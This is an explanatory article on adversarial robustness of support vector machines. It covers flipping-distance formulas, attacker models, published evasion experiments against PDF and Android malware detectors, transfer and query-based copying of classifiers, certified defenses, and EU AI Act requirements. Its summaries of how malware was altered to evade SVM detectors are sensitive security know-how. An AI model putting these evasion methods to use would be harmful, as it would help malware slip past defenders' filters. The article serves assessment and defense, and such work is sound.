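# Adversarial examples against support vector machines in safety-critical use, and what a robustness proof guarantees

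## What a support vector machine computes and how a small input change can flip its answer

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier, a program that takes a list of numbers describing an object and returns one of a fixed set of classes. These numbers, called features, might be the brightness of each pixel in a scan or how often certain words occur in an email. Engineers train an SVM on examples whose classes they know and then run it on new ones. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, list image classification, malware detection, intrusion detection and spam filtering among the fields that use SVMs and must account for attackers.

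An attacker who cannot change the classifier may still be able to change its input. An adversarial example is an input altered, within stated limits, so that the classifier changes its answer. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. For a linear SVM, the simplest kind, a short formula gives the exact size of the smallest alteration that works, but no such formula exists for the other kinds.

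### The decision function

Take two classes, −1 and +1. A linear SVM separates them with a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. A weight vector w and an offset b fix its position. The score of an input x is

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and the sign of the score gives the class. (Some papers, Ranzato and Zanella's among them, subtract b instead of adding it.)

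Many hyperplanes may separate the same training examples. SVM training picks the one farthest from its nearest example, and the distance to that example is the margin. A wide margin tends to mean fewer errors on new data. Real data seldom separate cleanly, so most SVMs in practice use a "soft" margin, which lets some examples fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the hyperplane. Training penalizes these violations, and a higher value of the parameter C makes the penalty larger.

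The solution turns out to depend on only some of the training examples. These are the support vectors, and the score is a weighted sum over them:

f(x) = Σ α_i y_i k(x_i, x) + b

Here x_i is a support vector, y_i its class, α_i its weight, and k the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Three kernels cover most uses:

- linear: k(x_i, x) = x_i·x
- polynomial: k(x_i, x) = (x_i·x + c)^d, for a constant c and a degree d
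- Gaussian, or radial basis function (RBF): k(x_i, x) = exp(−γ‖x_i − x‖²), where ‖x_i − x‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance

With the linear kernel, the sum reduces to w·x + b, where w = Σ α_i y_i x_i. With the RBF kernel, each support vector adds or subtracts a bump centred on itself, and γ sets how narrow the bump is. Each of the two nonlinear kernels equals a dot product φ(x_i)·φ(x), where φ maps the inputs into a space with more dimensions, called the feature space. The SVM's boundary is a flat hyperplane in the feature space but is curved in the original input space.

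The score is not a probability. *Support Vector Machines*, a documentation page for the popular Python library scikit-learn, lists this among the method's drawbacks. The score also has no natural unit, because multiplying w and b by ten makes every score ten times larger without changing any class. A score of 2 therefore doesn't indicate how hard it is to flip an input's class until something else fixes the scale.

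For more than two classes, the usual method is one-versus-one voting. With m classes, engineers train one SVM for each pair, or m(m − 1)/2 in all, which is 45 for the ten digits. Each SVM votes for one class of its pair, and the class with the most votes wins. Software often breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the class with the lowest index, but Ranzato and Zanella, who aim to prove robustness, have their classifier return every tied class. An attacker may need to flip only one SVM to change the answer. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, class 4 wins all nine of its contests and class 9 loses only to class 4. If the attacker flips the SVM that compares 4 with 9, class 9 wins by nine votes to eight.

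### Perturbation sets and stability

Anyone claiming that an SVM resists small changes to an input x must specify the perturbation set P(x), which contains every altered version of x that the claim covers. Most papers define P(x) using a distance. The L∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single feature, and the L2 distance is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of squared changes. Brightening each of 784 pixels by 0.01 is a change of size 0.01 in L∞ and 0.28 in L2. The most common choice of P(x) is an L∞ ball of radius δ around x, which contains every input whose features each differ from those of x by at most δ.

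A classifier is stable at x if it gives every input in P(x) the same class as x. Ranzato and Zanella illustrate this with a toy SVM with two features, four support vectors and a polynomial kernel of degree 2. It assigns the point (5, 1) to class +1. With δ = 1, the perturbation set is the square in which the first feature runs from 4 to 6 and the second from 0 to 2. The curved boundary passes outside this square, so the SVM is stable at (5, 1). Liu, Gu and Qin (2023) express the same condition as a minimisation in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*. They multiply the score by the predicted class, find the lowest value of this product over P(x), and check that it is above zero.

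This definition does not use the true class of x. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) makes the same point about a closely related measure, the distance to the nearest boundary, which can be estimated even on unlabelled data. An SVM can therefore misclassify x and keep giving the same wrong answer when x changes slightly.

### The exact flipping distance of a linear SVM

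Suppose f(x) is positive and the attacker may change each feature by at most δ. Call the change η. The new score is

f(x + η) = f(x) + w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ

Each feature has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can deal with them one at a time. Where w_j is positive, the most damaging move is to lower that feature by δ; where w_j is negative, it is to raise it by δ. Either way the score drops by δ|w_j|. The lowest score within reach is therefore

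f(x) − δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = f(x) − δ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute weights. This reaches zero when δ = f(x)/‖w‖₁. A negative score works the same way with the signs reversed, so the L∞ flipping distance is

|f(x)| / ‖w‖₁

If δ is smaller than this value, no attack in the ball can succeed, and if it is larger, the attack just described succeeds. A two-class linear SVM is thus a rare case in which a single division determines whether a successful attack exists.

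For L2, the attacker does best to move straight towards the hyperplane, and the distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives the change that lands exactly on the boundary, −f(x)w/‖w‖₂². Both results are instances of a general rule in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning. For an L_p distance, the rule divides the absolute value of the score by the L_q norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) contains a slightly stricter version that multiplies the score by the true class instead of taking its absolute value, so it certifies only inputs that the classifier gets right.

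For example, let w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −0.2 and x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4). The score is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.9. The absolute weights sum to 3.5, so the L∞ flipping distance is 0.9/3.5, or about 0.257. The attacker lowers the first and third features and raises the second by that amount, which gives about (0.343, 0.557, 0.143), where the score is zero. The L2 flipping distance is 0.9/2.291, or about 0.393.

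The formula assumes that every feature can move freely, but features often have limits. If they must lie between 0 and 1, the attack above is still valid because all three new values are in that range. But suppose the third feature had started at 0.1. The score would be 0.75 and the formula would give a distance of 0.214, yet the third feature can fall only to 0, which lowers the score by just 0.05. The other two must lower it by the remaining 0.70 at a rate of 3 per unit of δ, so the true distance is 0.233. Limits on valid values can never shrink the distance, so the formula never overestimates it. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) adds that changes to tabular or network data must respect the preprocessing pipeline as well as each feature's valid range.

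### How many tiny changes add up

A linear SVM that classifies 28 × 28 images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, has 784 weights. If their absolute values average 0.05, those values sum to 39.2. An image with a score of 2 then has an L∞ flipping distance of 2/39.2, or about 0.051. That is just over 13 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so an attacker who must store the image in 8 bits needs 14. Each pixel lowers the score by only about 0.0026 on average, but the attacker changes all 784 in the harmful direction, and together they lower it by 2.

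Random noise shifts the score far less, so an SVM that withstands sensor noise may still be easy to fool on purpose. If all the weights are about equal in size and each pixel moves up or down by 0.051 with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.07. The attacker needs a shift of 2, which is larger by a factor of 28, the square root of 784. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for linear classifiers in general, the L2 size of random noise that an input can withstand exceeds the size of the smallest deliberate change by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of features. For a linear SVM on images of handwritten 4s and 5s, they measured 0.97 for random noise and 0.08 for deliberate changes.

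The idea that small changes add up comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They reasoned from it that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. They tested logistic regression, a linear classifier that computes the same form of score as a linear SVM but is trained differently, on 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images. After they shifted every pixel by 0.25, up or down according to the sign of its weight, it misclassified 99%.

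That conclusion goes too far. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that as the number of features grows, the score tends to grow along with the change an attacker can make to it, and the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged the MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 and trained a linear SVM on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 change needed to flip 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the root-mean-square change per pixel stayed at about 0.16. They also built a set of 10,000-pixel images for which the SVM had no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was noise, and the right half was solid black or solid white, depending on the class. The SVM put all its weight on the right half, so flipping its answer meant turning that half grey, which would make a person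 unsure of the class too. This is consistent with the flipping distance formula, which depends on the score relative to ‖w‖₁. A large number of features is dangerous only when the score does not grow in proportion to ‖w‖₁.

### Why a wide training margin is no guarantee

SVM training maximises the distance from the boundary to the training examples, but this does not make the SVM's answer hard to flip for every new input. A new input can land anywhere, including right beside the hyperplane, because training does not constrain its distance. With a soft margin, even some of the training examples lie closer to the boundary than the margin.

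The margin is also the smallest distance from any training example to the boundary, and increasing it can reduce the average distance. Tanay and Griffin showed this on their half-black, half-white images after replacing 5% of them with pure noise. A soft-margin SVM tolerated the noise and kept almost the same weights. A hard-margin SVM, which has to separate every training example, tilted its boundary until w was about 87 degrees from the line joining the two class averages. It made no training errors, but barely visible changes to ordinary images flipped its answers.

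Standard training keeps ‖w‖₂ small, but an L∞ attacker exploits a large ‖w‖₁. A vector of 784 weights of 0.05 has an L2 length of 1.4, and so does a vector with one weight of 1.4 and zeros elsewhere. At the same score, the two have equal L2 flipping distances, but the L∞ distance is 28 times shorter for the first. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) sets out a training problem that would address this by requiring every training example to keep a score of at least 1 on the correct side after the worst L∞ change of a chosen size. By the derivation above, that amounts to subtracting a multiple of ‖w‖₁ from each score during training. Ordinary SVM training has no such term, and even the modified problem covers only the training examples.

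Shivaswamy and Jebara (2010) observed that rescaling the inputs can change the maximum-margin solution considerably. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres can therefore produce a different SVM, whose answers flip under different small input changes.

With a nonlinear kernel, the margin is a distance in feature space, not between inputs. For the RBF kernel, two inputs at L2 distance r lie √(2 − 2exp(−γr²)) apart in feature space. With γ = 1, a separation of 0.141 in feature space corresponds to r = 0.1. With γ = 100, the same separation corresponds to r = 0.01. Akaho (2018), in *Maximing the Margin in the Input Space*, warned that a standard SVM can end up with a very small margin in the input space for this reason. Akaho also explained that the flipping distance has no explicit formula here because the boundary is a complicated curved surface and an input may have several nearest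 points on it. Narrow kernels are not always fragile, since a different γ also changes where the boundary falls. But verifying the stability of a kernel SVM takes more complex methods than a short distance calculation.

### Why test accuracy does not measure this

Test accuracy is the share of held-out inputs that a classifier gets right. It cannot prove robustness, because it checks the classifier only at those inputs, and stability depends on how the classifier treats the inputs around them. Liu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about precision and F1-score, two other common measures of test-set performance.

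Still, the two might go together in practice. Fawzi and colleagues trained five SVMs on 2,000 images of 4s and 5s, each scaled to length 1, and searched for the smallest L2 change to each image that would flip its classification.

| SVM | Test error | Average smallest change found (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| RBF, wide (σ² = 1) | 1.1% | 0.16 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1% | 0.19 |
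| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| RBF, narrow (σ² = 0.1) | 0.5% | 0.32 |

For comparison, the nearest training image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average. The search may miss smaller changes, so the distances are upper bounds. In this table, a more accurate SVM is always harder to flip, so an assessor might be tempted to use test error as a stand-in for robustness.

The same paper contains a case where that would fail badly. The task is to tell images of a vertical line from images of a horizontal one, where every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the "vertical" images and darker by a in the "horizontal" ones. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels makes no errors, but its answer changes when each pixel is shifted by a, and a can be arbitrarily small. Fawzi and colleagues proved that no linear classifier with perfect accuracy on this task has a larger average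 L2 flipping distance than this one. The reverse failure is also possible, since a classifier that always returns the same class is perfectly stable but useless.

This sensitivity can also arise on an ordinary task. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear SVM on the MNIST 3s and 7s after whitening, a standard preprocessing step that rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. Test error improved slightly, to 1.5%, but the distance between an image and its adversarial counterpart fell to around 10⁻¹⁸, so small that any disturbance, random or deliberate, could change the answer. Rounding errors had left traces of variation in directions where the images do not really differ, and whitening amplified these traces until they dominated w. A minimum-variance threshold before rescaling would have avoided the problem, but nobody could have told from the test error that one was needed.

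## Who would attack an SVM and what a wrong answer costs

Random changes to an input rarely flip an SVM's answer, because most of their effects cancel out. An attacker who wants a particular answer can search for changes that produce it. Proving that no such change exists takes work, and whether it is worthwhile depends on who would attack, what they could alter and what would happen if they succeeded.

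### Why an error rate does not describe an attacker

A classifier's test accuracy predicts its later performance only if the inputs it receives in use come from the same distribution as its training and test data. This assumption is called stationarity, and attackers break it on purpose, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) point out in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*.

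Suppose a spam filter blocks 99.9% of spam from senders who don't try to evade it. A spammer with an account behind the filter can send variants to that account until one arrives, then mail that one to a million people. The same filter, unchanged, misses every email in this campaign.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call the crudest form of attack the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and hopes the classifier gets one wrong. Any classifier with a non-zero test error is vulnerable to it, and even a tiny error rate may not be enough protection. They cite earlier work on an artificial high-dimensional dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below 10⁻⁸.

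Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with the others about what makes errors dangerous. They expected a classifier to be easier to attack if its errors fill more of the input space. Goodfellow thought volume was mostly irrelevant, and that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. For example, the attack that shifts every pixel up or down by a fixed amount produces one point per image. These points have no volume, but most undefended models misclassify them.

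How much accuracy on ordinary inputs to give up for robustness depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose hardening a classifier raises its error rate on ordinary inputs by a and lowers its error rate on attacked inputs by s. The hardened classifier makes fewer errors overall once attacks exceed a/(a + s) of all inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image-recognition networks in which this break-even point is 7.1%, if all errors are equally harmful. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even point falls to about 0.8%.

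### Goal, knowledge and capability

An assessor therefore has to describe the attacker before measuring anything. Biggio and colleagues do this under three headings.

The attacker's goal is the harm they want to cause. An integrity violation gets a malicious input accepted as legitimate. An availability violation causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. A privacy violation extracts confidential information, such as a stored fingerprint template. The attacker may target one specific input or use any that works. For evasion, Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker wants the lowest score they can reach, because a defender could stop inputs that barely cross the boundary by moving the threshold slightly.

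The attacker's knowledge may cover any of five things:

- the training data
- the features, meaning how the system turns a file or an email into numbers
- the learning algorithm and the form of its decision function
- the trained parameters, such as the weights of a linear SVM
- feedback, such as the class that the deployed system returns for an input of the attacker's choice

An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the features and the trained SVM, while one with limited knowledge knows the features and the algorithm but must estimate the rest. Biggio and colleagues advise against relying on the features or the algorithm staying secret, and security studies usually assume that the attacker knows both.

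An attacker's capability is what they can change. Some attackers can poison the training data, while others can only alter inputs to a finished classifier. The assessor also records how many inputs the attacker controls, which features can change and in which direction, and which can change only together. A budget then caps the total change, and it should reflect how larger changes make the attack less effective. For example, a PDF padded with extra objects takes longer to transmit, so it infects fewer machines, and a spam email with too many altered words no longer sells anything.

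### Five to ten keywords in a malicious PDF

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues applied this model to SVMs that detect malicious PDF files. They used 500 malicious files from a public malware collection and 500 benign files from the web, split them at random into equal training and test sets, and averaged the results over five such splits. Each feature was the number of times one of about 100 structural keywords occurred in the file, capped at 100.

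The attacker wanted malicious files to pass as legitimate. They could add keywords but not remove any, since deleting an object tends to corrupt the file. The limit on added keywords ranged from 0 to 50. The researchers set each SVM's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of benign files, then measured how many malicious files got through.

With perfect knowledge, the attacker almost always evaded the linear SVM after adding 5 to 10 keywords, whatever the value of C. Each added copy of a keyword changes a linear score by that keyword's weight, so the attacker adds the most helpful keyword until it reaches its cap, then moves to the next. The first keyword added was usually /Linearized, which is found mainly in legitimate files. SVMs with an RBF kernel took more added keywords to evade, but they also became easier to evade as the attacker was allowed to add more.

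In the limited-knowledge test, the attacker had only 100 files, a fifth as many as the defender, and the target SVM's labels for them. The attacker trained a surrogate, a stand-in classifier, on these files and attacked it. The resulting files evaded the real SVM only slightly less often than those made with perfect knowledge.

A thousand files is a small sample, and keyword counts are a weak basis for a detector. Biggio and colleagues themselves questioned whether structure alone can reveal a malicious PDF. But the vulnerability extended beyond their data. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, describes a later experiment in which gradient-based attacks completely evaded a detector made of several SVMs.

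### What a more secure linear SVM gained

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis, Melis and colleagues attacked Drebin, a research detector for Android malware that uses a linear SVM. Drebin examines an app without running it and records whether each of many features is present, such as a request for permission to send text messages. The team used the 10,000 most informative features and a dataset of 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 apps, reserved another 30,000 for the attacker's surrogate model and tested on the rest, with a threshold that flagged 1% of benign apps.

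An attacker with perfect knowledge could cut the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing only two features per app. Two changes were enough because switching a yes-or-no feature changes the score by the size of its weight, and the largest weight was about 2.5. Demontis and colleagues therefore trained a second linear SVM, Sec-SVM, with an upper and a lower limit on every weight. Its largest weight was about 0.5, and its detection rate fell to 60% only after fifteen changes. That is 7.5 times as many, which Demontis and colleagues round up to "about ten times". However, Sec-SVM caught slightly less unmodified malware than the ordinary SVM.

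This defence works against attackers who can make only a few changes, but it could backfire against others. If the attacker's total change, summed over all features (an L1 distance), is limited, the flipping distance of a linear SVM is the score divided by its largest absolute weight. Of the two SVMs compared earlier, the one with 784 small, equal weights had an L∞ flipping distance 28 times shorter than the one with a single large weight. Its L1 flipping distance is 28 times longer, so which SVM is more secure depends on the attacker.

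The same study also tested changes that weren't aimed at a particular detector, by running malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code to protect it from copying. Some settings encrypted most of the code, but detection never fell below 90% with the threshold set at 1% false alarms, whereas two well-chosen changes lowered detection far more.

However, limiting the weights cannot make up for poor features. When Demontis and colleagues let the attacker make many changes that imitated benign apps, the malware's features became almost the same as those of benign software. No classifier using only those features could then separate the two.

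### Why keeping the SVM secret gives limited protection

An attack designed for one model often works on another that solves the same task, a property called transfer. Attacks transfer between linear SVMs because the best L∞ attack depends only on the sign of each weight, and two SVMs trained on similar data tend to have the same signs on their largest weights. If the attacker correctly guesses the signs of weights that make up a share p of ‖w‖₁, changing every feature by δ moves the score by (2p − 1)δ‖w‖₁, compared with δ‖w‖₁ when every sign is correct.

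In the earlier example of a 784-pixel image, the flipping distance was 0.051. If the attacker's surrogate gets the signs right for 80% of the total weight, the attack needs a change of 0.085 per pixel. Secrecy makes the required change larger but doesn't prevent the attack. The attack stops working only when that share, p, falls to one half, which is no better than guessing.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) tested transfer on MNIST images of 8s and 9s. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker never queried the target. The table gives the share of test images each target misclassified when the attacker could change an image by up to 2 in L2 norm, or about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly. The surrogate is a linear SVM with C = 0.01.

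| Target SVM | No attack | Attack on the target itself | Transfer, surrogate with 5,900 images | Transfer, surrogate with a fifth of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, C = 100 | 3% | 100% | 80% | 72% |
| Linear, C = 0.01 | 2% | 79% | 70% | 66% |
| RBF, C = 100 | 1% | 81% | 53% | 49% |
| RBF, C = 1 | 1% | 66% | 50% | 47% |

The choice of surrogate strongly affected how well the attack transferred. When the attacker used a linear SVM with C = 100, trained on all 5,900 images, a target of exactly the same type misclassified only 27% of the adversarial images. A high C makes the surrogate fit the quirks of its own training images, and the attack exploits quirks that the target does not share. An assessor who tries one poor surrogate could easily conclude that transfer is not a threat. Demontis and colleagues found that success depended on how closely the gradients of the two models aligned.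 The gradient is the direction in which the score changes fastest, and for a linear SVM it is w.

Adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a linear SVM misclassified 91.43% of images that had been altered to fool a logistic regression model. That figure probably overstates what an attacker could achieve, because the two models were trained on the same images and the change was large, at 0.25 per pixel.

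The same paper tested how an attacker with almost no training data could build a surrogate from queries. Starting from 100 images, the researchers queried an SVM for labels, trained a neural network on them and used that network to choose the next queries. After 102,400 queries, the network matched the SVM's label on 83.79% of test images. A version that used 3,600 queries reached 77.22%. Limiting queries therefore makes copying harder, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who can collect similar data elsewhere.

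### Where a wrong answer could injure someone

The two malware studies concern security, where a wrong answer typically leads to the loss of data or money. Evidence that SVMs make decisions on which lives depend is harder to find. Liu and colleagues describe them as widely used in safety-critical fields, but they support this with a citation and do not name a device in service. Biggio and colleagues count SVMs among the most successful techniques for spam filtering, intrusion detection and malware detection. This judgement about the field does not establish how many installed systems contain an SVM.

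Researchers have built well-known SVM prototypes for tasks where errors can injure people. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published a pedestrian detector in 2005 that applies a linear SVM to the directions of edges in an image. Ali Shoeb and John Guttag published a seizure detector in 2010 that applies an SVM to recordings of brain activity. Both pairs tested their detectors on stored data, not in a car's braking system or a bedside alarm.

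In such uses the two possible errors have very different consequences. If a seizure alarm misses a seizure, nobody comes to help. If it goes off too often, carers may start to ignore it, so an attacker could do harm just by causing false alarms. Intrusion detection has the same weakness even without an attacker. Some detectors use a one-class SVM, which learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags everything else. Biggio and colleagues note that much unusual traffic is harmless and that accurate detectors of this kind often raise many false alarms.

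An assessor should ask separately whether an SVM controls anything dangerous and whether anybody has a reason to fool it. Spam and malware filters certainly have attackers. A wrong answer from a pedestrian or seizure detector could do more harm, but the motive for attacking one is less obvious, so the case for verifying it has to start from a plausible attacker or from faults that could produce the same inputs by accident.

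### Whether real attackers work this way

The PDF and Android attacks were laboratory experiments. Attackers outside the laboratory often have easier options. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios that papers on defences use to justify their work and found most of them unconvincing. They could not find a real system whose attacker needed to make a change that people could not notice. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. This works every time and needs no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who wants to beat a traffic camera can cover the number plate. Malware authors can rewrite an entire program, so they have no reason to start from a random sample and stay close to it.

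They also tested what happens when an attacker ignores the usual limits. At the time, the strongest defence on MNIST was a neural network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Changing only the background pixels, by any amount, left the digit readable but made the network get every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

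*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), written by a team that included staff from Meta and Norton, reports abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), that team could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that such attacks are poorly suited to network intrusion detection because outsiders cannot see the model's gradients, the systems are not built to answer their queries, and network features constrain one another. It considers changes made without any knowledge of the model the more practical threat.

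Attackers who adapt to a classifier are well documented. In 2006 spammers began putting their messages into images, where text filters could not read them. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added noise to defeat it, as Biggio and colleagues recount. Spammers also misspell telltale words, turning "cheap" into "che4p". These are all ways of searching for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and none requires calculus.

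An attacker who doesn't use gradients may still be a threat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one at each step, without using a gradient. Against the linear SVM in the PDF study, the optimal attack was to add the same keyword several times, which a patient person might discover by trial and error. Defenders also seldom learn how someone made a file that went undetected, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

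The dispute over gradients does not affect a robustness proof, because the proof covers every input in the perturbation set P(x), however an attacker might find it. The other objection is more serious, because a proof about small pixel changes does not cover a knocked-over stop sign, a rewritten program or a line drawn across a digit. If the attacker's easiest route lies outside P(x), a correct proof can leave the system no safer against that attacker.

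### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including what the article calls adversarial examples, inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. The article does not prescribe a perturbation size, a test or a proof, so providers have to justify their own choice.

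Whether Article 15 applies depends on what the SVM is used for. An SVM would normally count as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside approval or a safety component of critical infrastructure. The Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the infrastructure category, so a malware filter, the kind of SVM with the best-documented attackers, may well fall outside the article.

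The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to no later than 2 December 2027 and the second to no later than 2 August 2028. An assessor should therefore check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies to a particular system.

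## Choosing which input changes the robustness claim covers

A robustness proof covers only the inputs in the perturbation set P(x), so choosing that set is the assessor's first substantive decision. The assessor cannot leave this choice to a verifier, because it depends on how an input can change before reaching the SVM.

An SVM that is stable over one set is also stable over every set inside it. A proof for δ = 0.03 also covers δ = 0.02, but not δ = 0.04. An assessor who is unsure whether a change is possible can therefore safely include it, though the proof may then fail because of an input that nobody could produce.

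### The L∞ ball and the frame

Ranzato and Zanella verify SVMs on greyscale images whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Their main set is an L∞ ball clipped to valid values:

P(x) = {x′ : x′_j ∈ [x_j − δ, x_j + δ] ∩ [0, 1] for every pixel j}

With δ = 0.03, a mid-grey pixel of 0.50 may take any value from 0.47 to 0.53, while a black pixel may only rise, from 0 to 0.03.

On the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, δ = 0.03 is 7.65 grey levels. An attacker who has to write whole levels can therefore change a pixel by at most 7 within this limit. Research on attacks commonly uses a slightly larger limit of 8/255, or about 0.0314, and Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, trained several models to resist changes of that size. A proof for δ = 0.03 does not cover changes of 8/255.

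Liu and colleagues define the same ball without clipping, so for a black pixel it includes values down to −0.03, which no image can contain. A proof over this larger set also covers the clipped one. A failed proof is harder to interpret, since the input that breaks stability may be an impossible image. This is likely with handwritten digits, because most of their pixels are pure black and the unclipped range for each of those is twice as wide as the clipped range.

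Ranzato and Zanella's second set is the frame. Pixels within t of the edge may take any value from 0 to 1, and the rest stay fixed. This models an attack that other researchers had already used against neural networks, drawing a border around a picture. In a 28 × 28 image, a frame two pixels thick contains 784 − 24² = 208 pixels.

Neither set contains the other, so proving an SVM stable over one does not prove it stable over the other. The linear SVM described earlier has 784 weights that average 0.05 in absolute value. If an image has a score of 2, the score can fall by at most 1.18 over the ball with δ = 0.03, so the SVM is stable there. But if the image's two-pixel border is black and half of the border's 208 pixels have weights of −0.05, turning those 104 pixels white lowers the score by 5.2 and flips the answer.

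Frames usually do less damage on MNIST, because digits seldom reach the border and a linear SVM gives a weight of exactly zero to any pixel that is black in every support vector. Garments in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs in the same format, often reach the border, and Ranzato and Zanella found robustness to frames much harder to prove on that dataset.

### Trivial-looking changes outside a small ball

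Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the right makes no difference to a reader, but in L∞ it can be the largest change possible. Where a white stroke meets the black background, the move changes a pixel's value from 0 to 1, which is 33 times the limit when δ = 0.03. A slight rotation causes similar changes along the edges of the strokes. A lamp that brightens every pixel by 0.1 produces a change more than three times the limit. In *Position*, a paper on what certificates do for security, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that sets defined by such distances are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

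Enlarging the ball is a poor remedy because it also adds many unrelated changes. Including the one-pixel shift requires δ = 1, and that ball contains every possible image. The lighting change needs only δ = 0.1, but that ball also contains every pattern of separate pixel changes up to 0.1. For a linear SVM, ignoring pixels that reach 0 or 1, brightening the whole image by c changes the score by c(w₁ + … + wₙ), while the worst pattern of pixel changes up to c changes it by c‖w‖₁. If half of the 784 weights are 0.05 and half are −0.05, uniform brightening doesn't change the score, but another pattern in the δ = 0.1 ball lowers it by 3.9.

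Describing the change itself is better. For uniform lighting, P(x) then has one free number, c. For whole-pixel shifts of at most one pixel horizontally and vertically, P(x) contains nine images, including the original, and running the SVM on all nine shows whether its classification changes, without a verifier.

Attackers can exploit the gap. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) attacked neural networks that give a certificate with each answer, guaranteeing that every image within a certain distance would get the same answer. Their method sets no fixed limit on the size of the change, but it penalises changes that are rough, shift the average colour, or affect red, green and blue differently. The altered image therefore tends to look like the original under slightly different light. The method also searches for images far enough inside the wrong class to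 receive a certificate.

Some of the networks had certificates for changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They misclassified and certified an average of about 33% of the attack images, but correctly classified and certified only 28% to 29% of the unaltered ones. All the certificates were true, because each covered changes to the altered image, which the attack had moved far outside the ball around the original.

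Another type of network has certificates that give an L2 radius. In one setting on CIFAR-10, the average radius was 0.65 for attack images and 0.47 for natural ones, so a user who trusted large radii would have trusted the attack images more than the natural ones. In the same setting on ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the average was 0.38 for attack images and 0.61 for natural ones, so an unusually small radius might have been a weak warning of an attack.

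Ghiasi and colleagues did not test SVMs, but SVMs share the weakness because the definition of stability does not depend on the true class. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate measures the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different answer, whether or not someone has already altered the original input. A proof for a clean test image rules out every attack that starts from that image and stays within P(x), but a certificate for an input received in use does not show that the input is clean.

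### Changes that alter the true class

The set P(x) can also be too large. If changes within P(x) can turn a 3 into a 5, an SVM that is stable at the 3 must give both digits the same label, so at least one label is wrong.

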